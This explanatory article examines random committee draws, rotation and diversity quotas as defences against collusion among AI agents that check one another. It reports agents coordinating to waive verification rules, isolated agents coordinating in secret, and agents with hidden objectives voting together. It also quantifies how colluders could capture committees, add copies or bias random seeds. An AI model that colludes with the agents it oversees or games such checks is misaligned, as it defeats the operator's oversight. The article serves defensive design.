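# Random committee assignment and rotation as defences against collusion among AI agents

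## What collusion among AI agents is and how changing the participants is meant to stop it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. Developers now run agents in groups, and in some groups certain agents check, judge or vote on the others' output. These checks are of little use if the checkers collude with the agents they check. To counter this, the operator can change who takes part by choosing the checkers at random, replacing them at regular intervals, or requiring that they come from different developers.

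Suppose an operator can choose from a pool of 100 agents, of which 20 are colluders and 80 are honest, meaning only that they follow their rules. The operator forms committees of nine, and each committee decides by majority vote whether, for example, to accept a piece of software. Colluders capture a committee when they hold at least five of its seats. If the 20 colluders could pick their own seats, they could capture four committees at the same time. If the operator fills the seats by random draw instead, a committee has 1.8 colluders on average, and colluders capture it in about 1.5% of draws.

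Rotation means regularly changing committee members, partners or role holders, either by replacement or by reshuffling. Replacement brings in a fresh agent with no memory of earlier rounds, so it can reduce the number of colluders from 20 to 19. Reshuffling moves existing agents to new seats with their memories intact, so the pool still holds 20 colluders. A diversity quota caps the seats that may go to one owner's agents or to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share much of their design and training. A cap of four seats would be certain to prevent capture only if all 20 colluders came from the same family. All three measures are appealing because the operator can use them without knowing which agents the 20 are.

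### Collusion and useful cooperation

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that breaks the rules or the purpose they were given, for their own gain or score. Coordination alone is not collusion, since people mostly build groups of agents to work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey by Hammond and colleagues, defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Markets are the classic setting for collusion, but the survey explains that it is also a problem for AI safety, because many methods for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to test or oversee another and fail if the two cooperate.

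"Unwanted" is harder to define precisely. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023) does so using utilities, numbers that express how well an agent does by its own goals. It compares two joint policies, π and π′, each of which specifies how every agent behaves. The second is weakly collusive relative to the first if U(π′) > U(π) for at least two agents, the colluders, and U(π′) < U(π) for at least one other, the victim. It is strongly collusive if both policies are also Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. This definition requires neither secrecy nor intention, because the harm is the same without them. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) does include secrecy in its definition of collusion.

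Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, reject the utility-based definition for language-model agents because they doubt that such agents have coherent utilities and because the injured party may not be one of the players. Their example is the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By their account, the attack harmed Hugging Face but left no agent worse off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, coordinated on a shared message board, and that some risked failing their own task to help the rest.

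Rose and colleagues therefore leave it to the operator or another outside party to say which actions are harmful. In their definition, a group colludes when its members have communicated, even if only through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and all of them then take the harmful action. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the action. Checking that means rerunning the episode without the message, which an investigator often cannot do, so they settle for correlation. This approach suits committees better than the one built on utilities, because when five colluders approve faulty software, the victim is the operator, who is not a committee member.

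### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate to arrange it and tacit when each observes the others' behaviour and adjusts its own to match. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the best-known demonstration of tacit collusion, a 2020 set of simulations by Calvano and colleagues. In these simulations, pricing programs for competing firms learned by trial and error which prices were profitable, and they settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Language-model agents can collude in either way. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), agents worked in pairs, each testing a piece of code it had been given and then accepting or rejecting the other's testing work. Some pairs agreed in their chat to waive a rule for accepting that work, and in others one agent began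 by relaxing the rule privately.

The distinction between the two may not hold for AI agents, whose communication can look quite unlike that of people, and it is especially hard to apply to copies. An agent that meets a near-copy of itself may reason that the copy will choose whatever it chooses, and cooperate for that reason alone. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists it as a way for similar agents to avoid conflict, which would be welcome, but on a committee the same reasoning could lead copies to vote through a decision that the operator does not want. The two agents need not have met before and exchange no messages, so rotation has no relationship to interrupt and a message log would not reveal their cooperation. A quota on copies would still limit their seats.

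### Agents that make the same mistake

Agents can also vote the same way because they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This agreement was substantially more common between models that shared a developer or base architecture. It was also more common between models that were individually more accurate, so better models may not bring more independent judgement.

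Using models from different developers does not guarantee independence either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known yes-or-no outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It offers overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as explanations. The correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Even forecasters that stayed near 50% on every question would show strongly correlated errors. Some of the questions may also have leaked into the training data.

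All of this can look like collusion in the records, though none of it is. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing coordination from mere correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical study of agents that edited a wiki, describes a plausible but subtly flawed analysis that gave a "highly significant" sign of collusion, with a p-value of about 0.0005. In the corrected analysis, the dominant pattern in that statistic was agents editing in sessions of their own. The agents did also coordinate, in 4,320 revisions flagged as communication.

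Which remedy can work depends on whether a committee's members are colluding or just making the same mistake. If nine honest agents all miss the same bug, they will unanimously accept faulty software, and nine others drawn from a pool with the same blind spot will do the same. Of the three measures, only the diversity quota addresses shared error as well as collusion, and it helps only to the extent that the model families make different mistakes.

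### What makes collusion last

A colluder that breaks an arrangement usually gains once, and what holds it back is the loss of later favours. The arrangement is therefore sturdier when the same parties expect to meet again. From the economics of repeated games Idowu and colleagues collect a fuller list of helpful conditions:

- few actors, who meet repeatedly and can observe one another;
- high stakes and clear gains for all of them;
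- barriers that keep newcomers out;
- the means to detect a member that cheats on the others, and a credible punishment for it;
- weak or fragmented monitoring from outside.

Data from German petrol stations give some support to the condition that participants be few. The stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports work by Assad and colleagues, who found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, compared with 9% across non-monopoly markets. This evidence is indirect because collusion is inferred from margins.

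Drawing committees at random counters two conditions that help collusion, small numbers and repeated meetings. In a fixed committee of nine, a colluder has eight colleagues to win over and meets them every time. When each committee is drawn from a pool of 100, the colluder has 99 possible colleagues, and the probability that any particular one will share its next committee is 8 in 99, or about 8%. A colluder that does another agent a favour may therefore wait a long time for it to be returned. As long as the draw is unpredictable, the colluder also doesn't know in advance which agents to approach.

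Rotation limits how long agents hold their seats. An agent about to lose its seat has few favours left to collect and little retaliation to fear, so promises and threats do less to sustain collusion. Where rotation replaces members, it also makes it easier for newcomers to join, and they had no part in earlier arrangements. The diversity quota addresses the small number of independent actors rather than the number of agents, since nine agents from one owner may amount to a single actor with nine votes.

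All three measures leave outside monitoring weak and the stakes high. Idowu and colleagues warn that structural measures can even weaken monitoring by scattering the evidence across a system and making it too expensive to follow.

The list also assumes that colluders are tempted to cheat one another. AI agents may instead want the same thing, in which case they have no need to police each other. *Colosseum* (2026) studies agents that are supposed to serve a common goal while some of them have hidden objectives, for instance in their model weights. Two agents with the same hidden objective could vote together on the first committee they share. The random draw still limits how many seats such agents get, but reshuffling would do little against them because their collusion does not depend on past dealings with each other.

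### From staff rotation to rotating agents

Idowu and colleagues sort the defences human institutions use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess combined with protection for whistleblowers, monitoring, market design, and governance. They look for a counterpart to each group among AI agents, and discuss changing the participants under two of the five.

Staff rotation is a governance measure. Agencies rotate their supervisors because a supervisor who deals with the same firms for years can come to see things as the firms do. The equivalent for AI agents is to rotate model versions, interaction partners and oversight. An operator might restart agents from a new random seed, retrain them on fresh data or move them to other tasks. It would also rotate the overseeing agents so that they do not become fixed on forms of collusion they already know.

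The remaining proposals come from market design. With identity rotation, agents meet under pseudonyms that change over time, so a colluder cannot recognise a former partner to reward or punish it. Operators can also keep bringing in new agents, retire weak ones and reshuffle the rest at random across groups. Finally, Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing models with different architectures, training procedures and providers, because agents built on one foundation model are more likely to converge on the same Schelling point, a choice that parties make without communicating because it stands out.

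Idowu and colleagues propose these mechanisms in what they describe as a primarily conceptual analysis, and do not test the full range experimentally. They cite an experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which larger numbers and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. As a precedent for the value of newcomers, they cite the French mobile market, where three operators had together avoided low-cost offers until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. Each of the three then responded with a low-cost brand. The analogy is loose because Free Mobile had its own commercial reason to undercut the others, whereas a new agent given the same reward as the colluders may have every reason to join them.

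Limits on contact between agents also hinder legitimate cooperation, and agents that cannot message each other directly may still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions.

AI agents differ from human staff in ways that both help and hinder the operator. An owner can copy an agent at almost no cost and, if the pool is open, turn 20 colluders into 40 before any draw. The owner can also reset an agent or alter it slightly to shed a bad record. Idowu and colleagues imagine a sanctioned "Model A" that returns as "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters changed. Changing pseudonyms would make this easier unless the operator can still see who is behind each one. Agents may adapt their strategies within hours or minutes, so the rotation schedules of human offices are a poor guide to how often agents should be rotated.

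An operator can give an AI agent all, part or none of its history, which no human institution can do with its staff. A civil servant who moves to another office remembers the old one, so rotating existing employees always reshuffles people who keep their memories. In Cahyono's experiments, the remaining colluder kept the habit of accepting unverified work after a fresh agent replaced its partner. The habit ended in every pair when both agents lost their memory.

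## Drawing committee members by lot

When an operator draws nine agents at random from a pool of 100, every group of nine is equally likely to become the committee. The probability of capture is therefore the share of those groups that contain at least five colluders.

### The probability of capture

Let the pool contain N agents, of which K are colluders, and let the committee have n seats. The probability that exactly k seats go to colluders is

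P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a when their order does not matter. C(K, k) counts the ways to choose the k colluders, C(N − K, n − k) counts the ways to fill the remaining seats with honest agents, and C(N, n) counts all possible committees. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. It describes draws without replacement, in which an agent that already has a seat cannot take another on the same committee.

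In the running example, N is 100, K is 20 and n is 9, which makes about 1.9 trillion possible committees. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 colluders and 1,581,580 ways to choose four of the 80 honest agents. The product is 24.5 billion committees with exactly five colluders, or 1.29% of the total. Committees with six colluders add 0.17%, and those with seven, eight or nine add a combined 0.01%. The probability of capture is the sum, 1.47%.

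The binomial distribution is a simpler formula that treats every seat as a fresh draw with a 20% chance of picking a colluder. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021) explains that this is equivalent to assuming an infinite pool. Here it gives 1.96%, which is too high because each colluder drawn lowers the share of colluders left in the pool. After four are drawn, only 16 of the remaining 96 agents are colluders. The two formulas nearly agree when the pool has thousands of agents and the committee is small.

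Most published work on this calculation concerns blockchains, which are ledgers kept jointly by many computers whose owners need not trust one another. Some blockchains save work by splitting the computers at random into committees that each check part of the transactions, a technique known as sharding. Their designers have to keep dishonest computers from taking over any committee. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, but a pool of agents may not meet its assumptions.

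### Committee size, share of colluders and threshold

The table gives the probability of capture for a pool of 100 agents, calculated with the formula above. A committee of three needs two votes under either a majority or a two-thirds rule.

| Committee and votes needed | 10 colluders | 20 colluders | 30 colluders | 40 colluders | 50 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seats, 2 votes | 2.6% | 10.1% | 21.3% | 35.1% | 50% |
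| 9 seats, majority (5) | 0.04% | 1.5% | 8.9% | 25.8% | 50% |
| 9 seats, two-thirds (6) | 0.001% | 0.18% | 2.0% | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| 21 seats, majority (11) | impossible | 0.015% | 1.4% | 14.6% | 50% |
| 21 seats, two-thirds (14) | impossible | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Larger committees are safer as long as colluders are a minority of the pool, because the share of colluders on a large committee tends to be closer to their share of the pool. If a fifth of the pool colludes, a committee of nine has 1.8 colluders on average, with a standard deviation of 1.15, so capture requires a draw 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A committee of 21 has 4.2 colluders on average, with a standard deviation of 1.64, so capture requires a draw 4.2 standard deviations above the average. However, 21 agents must then examine every case instead of nine.

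The committee size needed depends mostly on the gap between the colluders' share of the pool and the share of votes they need. *chainBoost* (2024) calculates committee sizes for a blockchain in which one third of the members can break a committee. To keep the risk below one in 1,000, it calls for at least 747 members if 25% of the pool is dishonest and 5,595 if 30% is. The bound it uses overstates the risk, so smaller committees would do, but the required size still grows steeply as the gap narrows. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) holds the dishonest share at 25% and varies the threshold. For a risk of about one in a million, a committee needs more than 600 members if a third of them can break it, but only 80 if it takes half.

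A two-thirds rule makes it harder for colluders to push a decision through but easier for them to block one. On a committee of nine that needs six votes to approve, four colluders can block any approval. With 20 colluders in the pool, the probability that they get those four seats is 7.6%, compared with 1.5% for the five they would need to block under majority rule. The higher threshold suits an operator who mainly fears that a committee will accept faulty software. It would be a poor choice for deciding whether to suspend a misbehaving agent, since the colluders would then want to block the decision.

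The operator has to know roughly how large the pool is, and in an open system its size changes. RapidChain, a blockchain design described in *An n/2 Byzantine node tolerate Blockchain Sharding approach* (2020), has its committees agree on a new committee size at set intervals, for example once a week. An operator of AI agents would need a similar routine, and would also have to revise its guess about the number of colluders, since a membership list doesn't show who is colluding.

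### One committee for many decisions, or a new one each time

Suppose there are 100 decisions to make. The operator can draw one committee of nine and keep it for all of them, or draw a new committee for each. Colluders have a 1.47% chance of capturing a fixed committee, which would give them control of all 100 decisions. If the operator redraws, colluders have the same chance at each decision. On average, they control 1.47 decisions either way.

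The two arrangements spread the risk differently. If p is the probability of capture in one draw, the probability of at least one capture in m independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^m

which for 100 draws comes to 77%. *Dynamically Sharded Ledgers on a Distributed Hash Table* (2024) uses the same expression for a blockchain whose committees may overlap, and compares it with simulated draws. Redrawing makes it likely that colluders will win something and very unlikely that they will win much. The probability that they control five or more of the 100 decisions is only 1.6%.

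Redrawing the committee therefore helps when colluders need lasting control to do harm. If they must win three decisions in a row, they have a 1.47% chance with a fixed committee and about one chance in 315,000 if a new committee is drawn for each decision. An honest committee may also notice and reverse what a captured one did the week before.

Redrawing the committee for each decision does harm when one captured decision is enough to cause serious damage. For example, if a committee lets an agent copy confidential data out of a company, no later committee can undo it. An operator who keeps one committee for 100 such requests has a 98.5% chance of getting through all of them safely, compared with 23% for an operator who redraws each time. This calculation leaves out the time that a fixed committee gives colluders to win over its honest members.

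Repeated submissions cause a similar problem. If an agent can resubmit rejected faulty code to a new committee, each attempt is another chance to draw a captured committee. After 47 attempts, the agent is more likely than not to have drawn at least one. The operator can send resubmissions back to the committee that rejected them, or limit their number.

Larger committees can offset the added risk of redrawing. Increasing the committee from nine seats to 21 cuts the probability of at least one capture in 100 draws from 77% to 1.5%, about the same as for a single draw of nine. Requiring approval from two separately drawn committees of nine lowers the probability to 2.1%. This takes 18 agents per decision instead of 21, but it lets colluders block an approval by capturing either committee.

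Several committees often work at the same time. The probability that colluders capture at least one cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for each committee. This limit holds even though the draws are not independent, since an agent on one committee may not be free to sit on another. If the operator divides 99 of the 100 agents among eleven committees of nine, the limit is 16%. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) applies this rule to a pool of 4,000 computers, 1,333 of them malicious. A committee of 240 fails with a probability below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, so with fewer than 20 such committees, the probability that at least one fails stays under 6 × 10⁻⁷.

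Dividing a pool into more committees makes each one smaller and therefore easier to capture. *An n/2 Byzantine node tolerate Blockchain Sharding approach* finds that a pool of 2,000 can be divided into at most ten committees if the risk is to stay at one in a million. Most companies run far fewer than 2,000 agents, so they will have to either accept larger risks than blockchain designers do or put a large part of the pool on each committee.

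### Owners who add agents to the pool

The formula assumes a fixed number of colluders, but in an open pool their owner can add copies of them. Adding 20 copies gives the colluders 40 of 120 places and raises the probability that they capture a committee of nine from 1.5% to 13.6%. Adding 60 copies gives them 80 of 160 places and raises the probability to 50%, even though the draw is still fair.

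When one party poses as many, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack, after Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur considered networks that guard against faulty computers by spreading work over many of them, a protection that such an attack can defeat. He showed that these attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions he called extreme and unrealistic, such as all parties having about equal resources. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the remedy researchers cited most often, and the only one that could potentially eliminate the attack completely. It works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and the survey points out that Douceur offered no method of ensuring this.

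*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports some evidence of invented identities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners. If those were all the owners, each had about 88 agents on average. Drawing committee members by lot from these accounts would have favoured the owners who had registered the most agents.

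An identity check has to limit how many places each owner can hold in the draw. Verifying that every agent is distinct is not enough, because one owner can register many distinct agents. Reid and colleagues recommend two controls that would together come close to enforcing this limit. Proof of personhood allows each human at most one root credential, on which their other credentials depend. The second control binds each agent to its human owner in a way that other agents and the surrounding systems can see. The operator could then draw owners first and take one agent from each, so that registering extra copies of an agent would not give an owner extra seats.

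*SAGA* (2025), a security design for AI agents, prevents agents from registering copies of themselves. Only users may register agents with the system's central provider, so a copy has to share its parent's identity and access keys, and the two would count as one agent in a draw. *SAGA* also requires every agent to have a unique registration, but this protects a draw only if the operator also caps how many agents each user may register.

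How hard these checks are depends on who runs the pool. A company that launches all of its own agents can act as the central authority and count them. On the open internet, according to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Existing systems instead let credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for long-running agents.

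Even a perfect identity check shows only who owns an agent. Twenty people with one verified agent each can still collude, and an attacker who takes over other people's agents gets committee seats under the owners' real names. Reid and colleagues count such takeovers as a form of Sybil attack.

#### Stakes

An operator who cannot verify owners can require a stake, which is a deposit that an owner pays for each agent in the pool and loses if the operator catches the agent breaking the rules. Owners can still add copies of an agent, so the stake has to make those copies cost more than they bring in.

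The owner who adds 20 copies raises the probability of capture from 1.5% to 13.6%. If a captured decision is worth $10,000 to that owner, the copies are worth about $1,200 per decision, or $60 each. The deposit deters the owner only if keeping a copy in the pool costs more than $60 per decision, counting both the money tied up and the risk of losing it. If the operator rarely detects collusion, that risk is small, so the deposit must be large.

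Honest owners pay the same deposit as colluders but can't recover it by controlling committee decisions. Unless the operator also pays for committee service, a stake high enough to keep colluders out may drive honest agents away first, which would raise the proportion of colluders. A rich owner can still buy a majority. Stakes therefore depend on owners having something close to the equal resources that Douceur thought unrealistic.

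### When colluders are not a minority

When 50 of 100 agents collude, they have an even chance of capturing a committee of any size, as the last column of the table shows. With more than 50 colluders, larger committees are more likely to be captured. With 60, the probability is 74% for a committee of nine and 85% for one of 21. *A p/2 Adversary Power Resistant Blockchain Sharding Approach* (2020) calculates that the risk is very high for a pool of 2,000 computers when half of them are dishonest. It gives this as the main reason why most sharded blockchains tolerate no more than a third.

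Committees that give scores rather than votes have the same limit. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) study panels of language models that grade an answer on several qualities. In their model, each judge usually reports the true score with some random error, but with a certain probability reports something else entirely. They assume that α, the average of these probabilities across the panel, is below one half.

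Their method replaces the average of the scores with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the scores is smallest. A single corrupted judge can shift an average as far as the scale allows, and a committee of nine drawn from the example pool has at least one colluder 88% of the time. The geometric median is harder to shift because each score pulls on it with the same force, however far away that score is. If most scores cluster near the truth, their combined pull outweighs the minority's and keeps the median close to them.

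The proof turns this into a bound. With a stated probability, the median lies no further from the true score than a fixed radius, set by the honest judges' errors, multiplied by

(1 − α − β) / √(1 − 2α − 2β)

where β is a safety margin for panels that turn out worse than average. The multiplier is about 1.03 when α and β add up to 0.2 and 1.34 at 0.4. It reaches 3.6 at 0.49 and grows without limit as the sum approaches one half, where the guarantee ends.

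For small committees, the guarantee is weak well before that. It holds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where N is now the number of judges. With nine judges and α at 0.2, β must stay below 0.3, so the highest probability the theorem can guarantee is 33%. The actual probability may be much higher. Acharya and colleagues note that in a committee of three, two corrupted judges defeat the geometric median regardless of α.

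The paper offers a short remark, not a theorem, about corrupted majorities. Corrupted judges who form a majority can imitate any pattern of scores, so the true score cannot be identified without further knowledge of how they behave. Suppose five judges on a committee of nine report a score of 2 and four report 8. The answer may deserve a 2, with four colluders inflating it, or an 8, with five colluders marking it down. The nine scores are identical in both cases, so no formula based only on the scores can tell them apart. The operator needs outside information, such as a test of the software or a human check.

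A minority in the pool can also grow after the operator has counted it. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that classical methods for tolerating faulty computers assume a fixed, known number of bad participants, whereas the compromised share of a group of AI agents can rise while it runs, for instance when one agent passes malicious instructions to the next. The hypergeometric calculation rests on the same assumption. If colluders can win over one honest member after the draw, they need to draw only four of the nine seats, and the probability of capture rises from 1.5% to 7.6%. If they can win over two, the probability is 25.6%.

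If all 100 agents are copies of one model, whatever leads one to collude may lead all of them to. Suppose there is a 20% chance that every agent colludes and an 80% chance that none does. The expected number of colluders is still 20, but the probability of capture is 20% for a committee of any size, and drawing members by lot does not reduce it.

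## Keeping the draw unpredictable and honest

The capture formula applies only if nobody can choose the result of the draw or act on it before the committee votes. If a colluder runs the draw and can repeat it in private, the low probability of capture gives no protection. The colluder needs 68 attempts on average to get a committee of nine with at least five colluders, and a computer can make that many in a fraction of a second.

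Colluders who cannot influence the draw can still gain from learning its result early. *Randomness*, a chapter of eth2book.info's online guide to the Ethereum blockchain, warns that attackers who know the future role holders could bribe them or force them offline. In the running example, colluders with time to win over three honest members capture the committee 57% of the time, and those with time to win over five always capture it. An owner who can compute the result while the pool is still open may also register new agents that are certain to win seats.

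A company that runs every agent itself can avoid all this by using an ordinary random number generator, as long as no agent can tamper with it and the draw takes place just before the vote. If the agents belong to different owners who distrust one another or the operator, those owners need a draw they can check.

### Selection by verifiable random function

With a verifiable random function (VRF), each agent draws its own lot and can prove the result to everyone else. *SoK of Used Cryptography in Blockchain* (2019) describes a VRF as three algorithms, which generate the keys, evaluate the function and verify the result. An operator could use them to fill a committee as follows:

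1. Each agent generates a secret key and a matching public key, and registers the public key before anyone knows the seed.
2. The operator publishes the seed, a random number that is the same for all agents.
3. Each agent evaluates the function on the seed and the name of the role, using its secret key. It gets a random-looking number, which it scales to lie between 0 and 1, and a proof. If the number is below a threshold, the agent has a seat.
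4. The agent attaches the number and the proof to its vote. Anyone can check them with the public key, without learning the secret one.

Until an agent votes, nobody without its secret key can tell whether it has a seat. Each key gives only one valid number for a given seed and role, so an agent that loses can't draw again with the same key. If it already knew the seed, it could try many keys until one won, so agents have to register their keys before the seed is known.

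The committee's size now varies. In a pool of 100, a threshold of 0.09 gives nine members on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If all members vote and the majority decides, colluders outnumber honest members in about 1.5% of draws, as they did with exactly nine seats. If any five votes are enough instead, the probability of capture rises to 2.9%, because some committees are large and therefore more likely to include five colluders.

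### Algorand

Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, designed a blockchain that selects its committees in this way. In each round, committee members have to agree on the next block of payments, which takes several steps. User i belongs to the committee for step s of round r if

H(SIGᵢ(r, s, Q)) ≤ p′

where Q is the current seed and SIGᵢ is the user's digital signature on the three values. H is a hash function, which turns the signature into what looks like a random number between 0 and 1, and p′ sets the expected size of the committee. The signature scheme allows only one valid signature per message, so signing and hashing together work as a simple VRF. The signature also serves as the credential that proves membership.

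Chen and Micali assume an adversary that can corrupt any user instantly, as long as honest users keep more than two thirds of the money in the system. Within that limit, it could still easily corrupt every member of a small committee if it knew who they were, so members reveal their credentials only when they act. In Algorand, a member sends its credential and its vote in the same message, so the vote is already spreading through the network by the time the adversary can identify the member.

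Algorand draws a new committee for every step, because an adversary could corrupt members between steps if the same ones had to act again. Members pass no private information to their successors. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) calls this player replaceability, meaning that security does not depend on any fixed participant staying honest or even online. Members also sign each message with a single-use key and then destroy it, so that an adversary who corrupts them later cannot make them sign a second, conflicting block.

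The seed must also be hard to manipulate. If it depended on the payments in the last block, whoever built that block could try small changes until the seed suited them. Chen and Micali calculate that someone with a thousandth of the money could then ensure that every round's leader, the user whose block the committee considers, was malicious. They instead compute the new seed from the leader's signature on the old one. A leader has only one valid signature, but it can sabotage its own block, in which case the system derives the seed without the signature. A malicious leader therefore has at least two seeds to choose from. Chen and Micali prove that if 80% of users are honest, the next leader is still honest with a probability above 74.24%.

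This proof, like Algorand's others, depends on the honest majority, on messages arriving in time and on a hash function that behaves as if it were perfectly random. The design also needs many users, about 1,500 per block, to meet its target failure probability of one in a trillion.

Algorand can also weight the draw by wealth. In the version that *Dandelion* (2021) describes, an account with w units of money counts as w entries, so an owner gains nothing by splitting money across many accounts. Like a stake, this deals with copied agents but favours the rich.

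Private selection protects honest members by making it harder for colluders to find them. It does little to stop a member from selling its vote, because the member can show a buyer its credential before voting. If one owner runs all 20 colluders, that owner also knows immediately which of them have seats.

### Ethereum and the last contributor

Ethereum builds its seed from the contributions of many participants, called validators. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each lasting 12 seconds. In each slot, one validator may add a block to the chain. The block contains the validator's signature on the epoch number, and the system mixes a hash of that signature into a running value called RANDAO. The guide compares this to passing a deck of cards around a table so that each player can shuffle it. The value at the end of an epoch determines which validators serve in a later one.

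A validator cannot choose its contribution, since it has only one valid signature, but it can withhold its block and forgo the reward. The validator in the last slot has seen all the other contributions, so it can compute the seed with and without its own and choose between them. Alpturer and Weinberg explain in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) that someone who controls the last two slots can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second or neither, which gives them four seeds to choose from. Someone who controls the last k slots can choose from 2^k seeds.

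If the operator of a committee of nine used such a seed, each extra outcome would give the colluders another chance of capture, just as a redraw does. If they control the last two contributions, their probability of capture rises from 1.5% to about 5.75%, and with the last five it reaches 38%. Colluders rarely control that many in a row. If each contribution has a 20% chance of coming from a colluder, they control the last two 4% of the time, and the average probability of capture across all cases is about 1.9%.

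Ethereum's committees are large enough to tolerate this bias, but a committee of nine would not be. An attacker with a third of the validators has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ of getting a two-thirds majority on a committee of 128, according to eth2book.info's *Committees*. Even if the attacker could choose among 1,024 seeds, the probability would stay below one in 100 billion.

Most research on RANDAO is about how many extra slots a manipulator could win. Alpturer and Weinberg calculate that a validator group with 20% of the stake could raise its share of slots to 20.68% at best, if everyone else is honest. In *Forking the RANDAO*, Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues add a second attack, in which the manipulator gets other validators' blocks discarded, and raise the figure to 20.96%. For a group with 30% of the stake, the second attack increases the share from 31.5% to 32.8%.

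These figures come from models. Nagy and colleagues also looked for manipulation in Ethereum's records from September 2022 to October 2024 and found no statistically significant evidence of it. Lido, the largest staking group, had 47,694 opportunities to choose between seeds. In 12,883 of them it published all its blocks even though withholding at least one would have won it more slots. Stakers' restraint when the gains were small is weak evidence of how colluders would act if they could capture a valuable decision. Nagy and colleagues expect manipulation in future because nothing in the protocol prevents it. Some blocks are also worth more than others, and *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) extends the calculations to manipulators who are after the most valuable ones.

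Colluders who don't hold the last slots may be able to buy influence over the seed from those who do. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents PayToBias, a program that auctions this influence on the blockchain. The seller reveals its contributions early so that bidders can compute every possible seed, and then has an incentive to produce the seed with the highest total bids.

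Making each contribution a VRF output does not remove the bias. aryaethn proposed this for Ethereum in *EIP-7998*, but a reply pointed out that the last validators would still have all the information they need to bias the seed when their turn comes. *Unpredictable RANDAO* proposes having a committee produce each contribution jointly. If colluders control the last k contributions, this reduces the number of possible outcomes from 2^k to k + 1. With five contributions, they would have six seeds to choose from instead of 32, and their probability of capturing a committee of nine would be 8.5% instead of 38%.

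Another remedy is a verifiable delay function, which is slow to compute but quick to check. The delay would force the last contributor to decide whether to publish before it could learn the result. According to eth2book.info, Ethereum has no active plan to adopt one.

### How long members serve

A committee that was honest when the operator drew it may not stay honest if colluders have enough time to corrupt a member between identifying it and its last vote. Ethereum's ordinary committees vote once and disband, and their members learn of their duties one to two epochs (roughly 6 to 13 minutes) ahead.

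Ethereum also has a sync committee, whose signatures help lightweight programs follow the chain without checking all of it. According to beaconcha.in's *Sync committee for a period*, the committee has 512 members and a term of 256 epochs. A term lasts a little over 27 hours, and the committee votes 8,192 times in that period. Ethereum's specification makes it possible to look up the members for the current and next terms. A briber can therefore have about 27 hours to approach a member before its term starts and another 27 while it serves.

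Suppose colluders need ten hours to win over each honest member of a committee of nine. In 13 minutes they win over nobody, and their chance of controlling the committee stays at 1.5%. By the end of a 27-hour term they have won over two members, which raises that chance to 25.6%. If they had also known the members 27 hours in advance, they would have won over five by then and would be certain to control the committee. The sync committee is harder to corrupt than this example suggests because a briber would have to win over far more members.

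AI agents may take much less than ten hours to corrupt, since a malicious instruction in a document they read can be enough. The safest term for them is a single vote, with the committee drawn immediately before it. This means drawing many committees, which adds risk, and a late draw won't help if colluders can send the same instruction to the whole pool.

### VeriLLM

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to checking AI outputs. The system runs language models on computers owned by strangers, who earn fees for the work. Someone running a model could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one, and someone checking the output could save money by approving it without looking.

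The scheduler, a coordinating program, evaluates a VRF on the user's request and the number of eligible computers, then uses the output to shuffle the list of those computers. The first computer on the shuffled list runs the model, and the next few verify its work. The scheduler publishes the VRF output and its proof so that others can repeat the shuffle.

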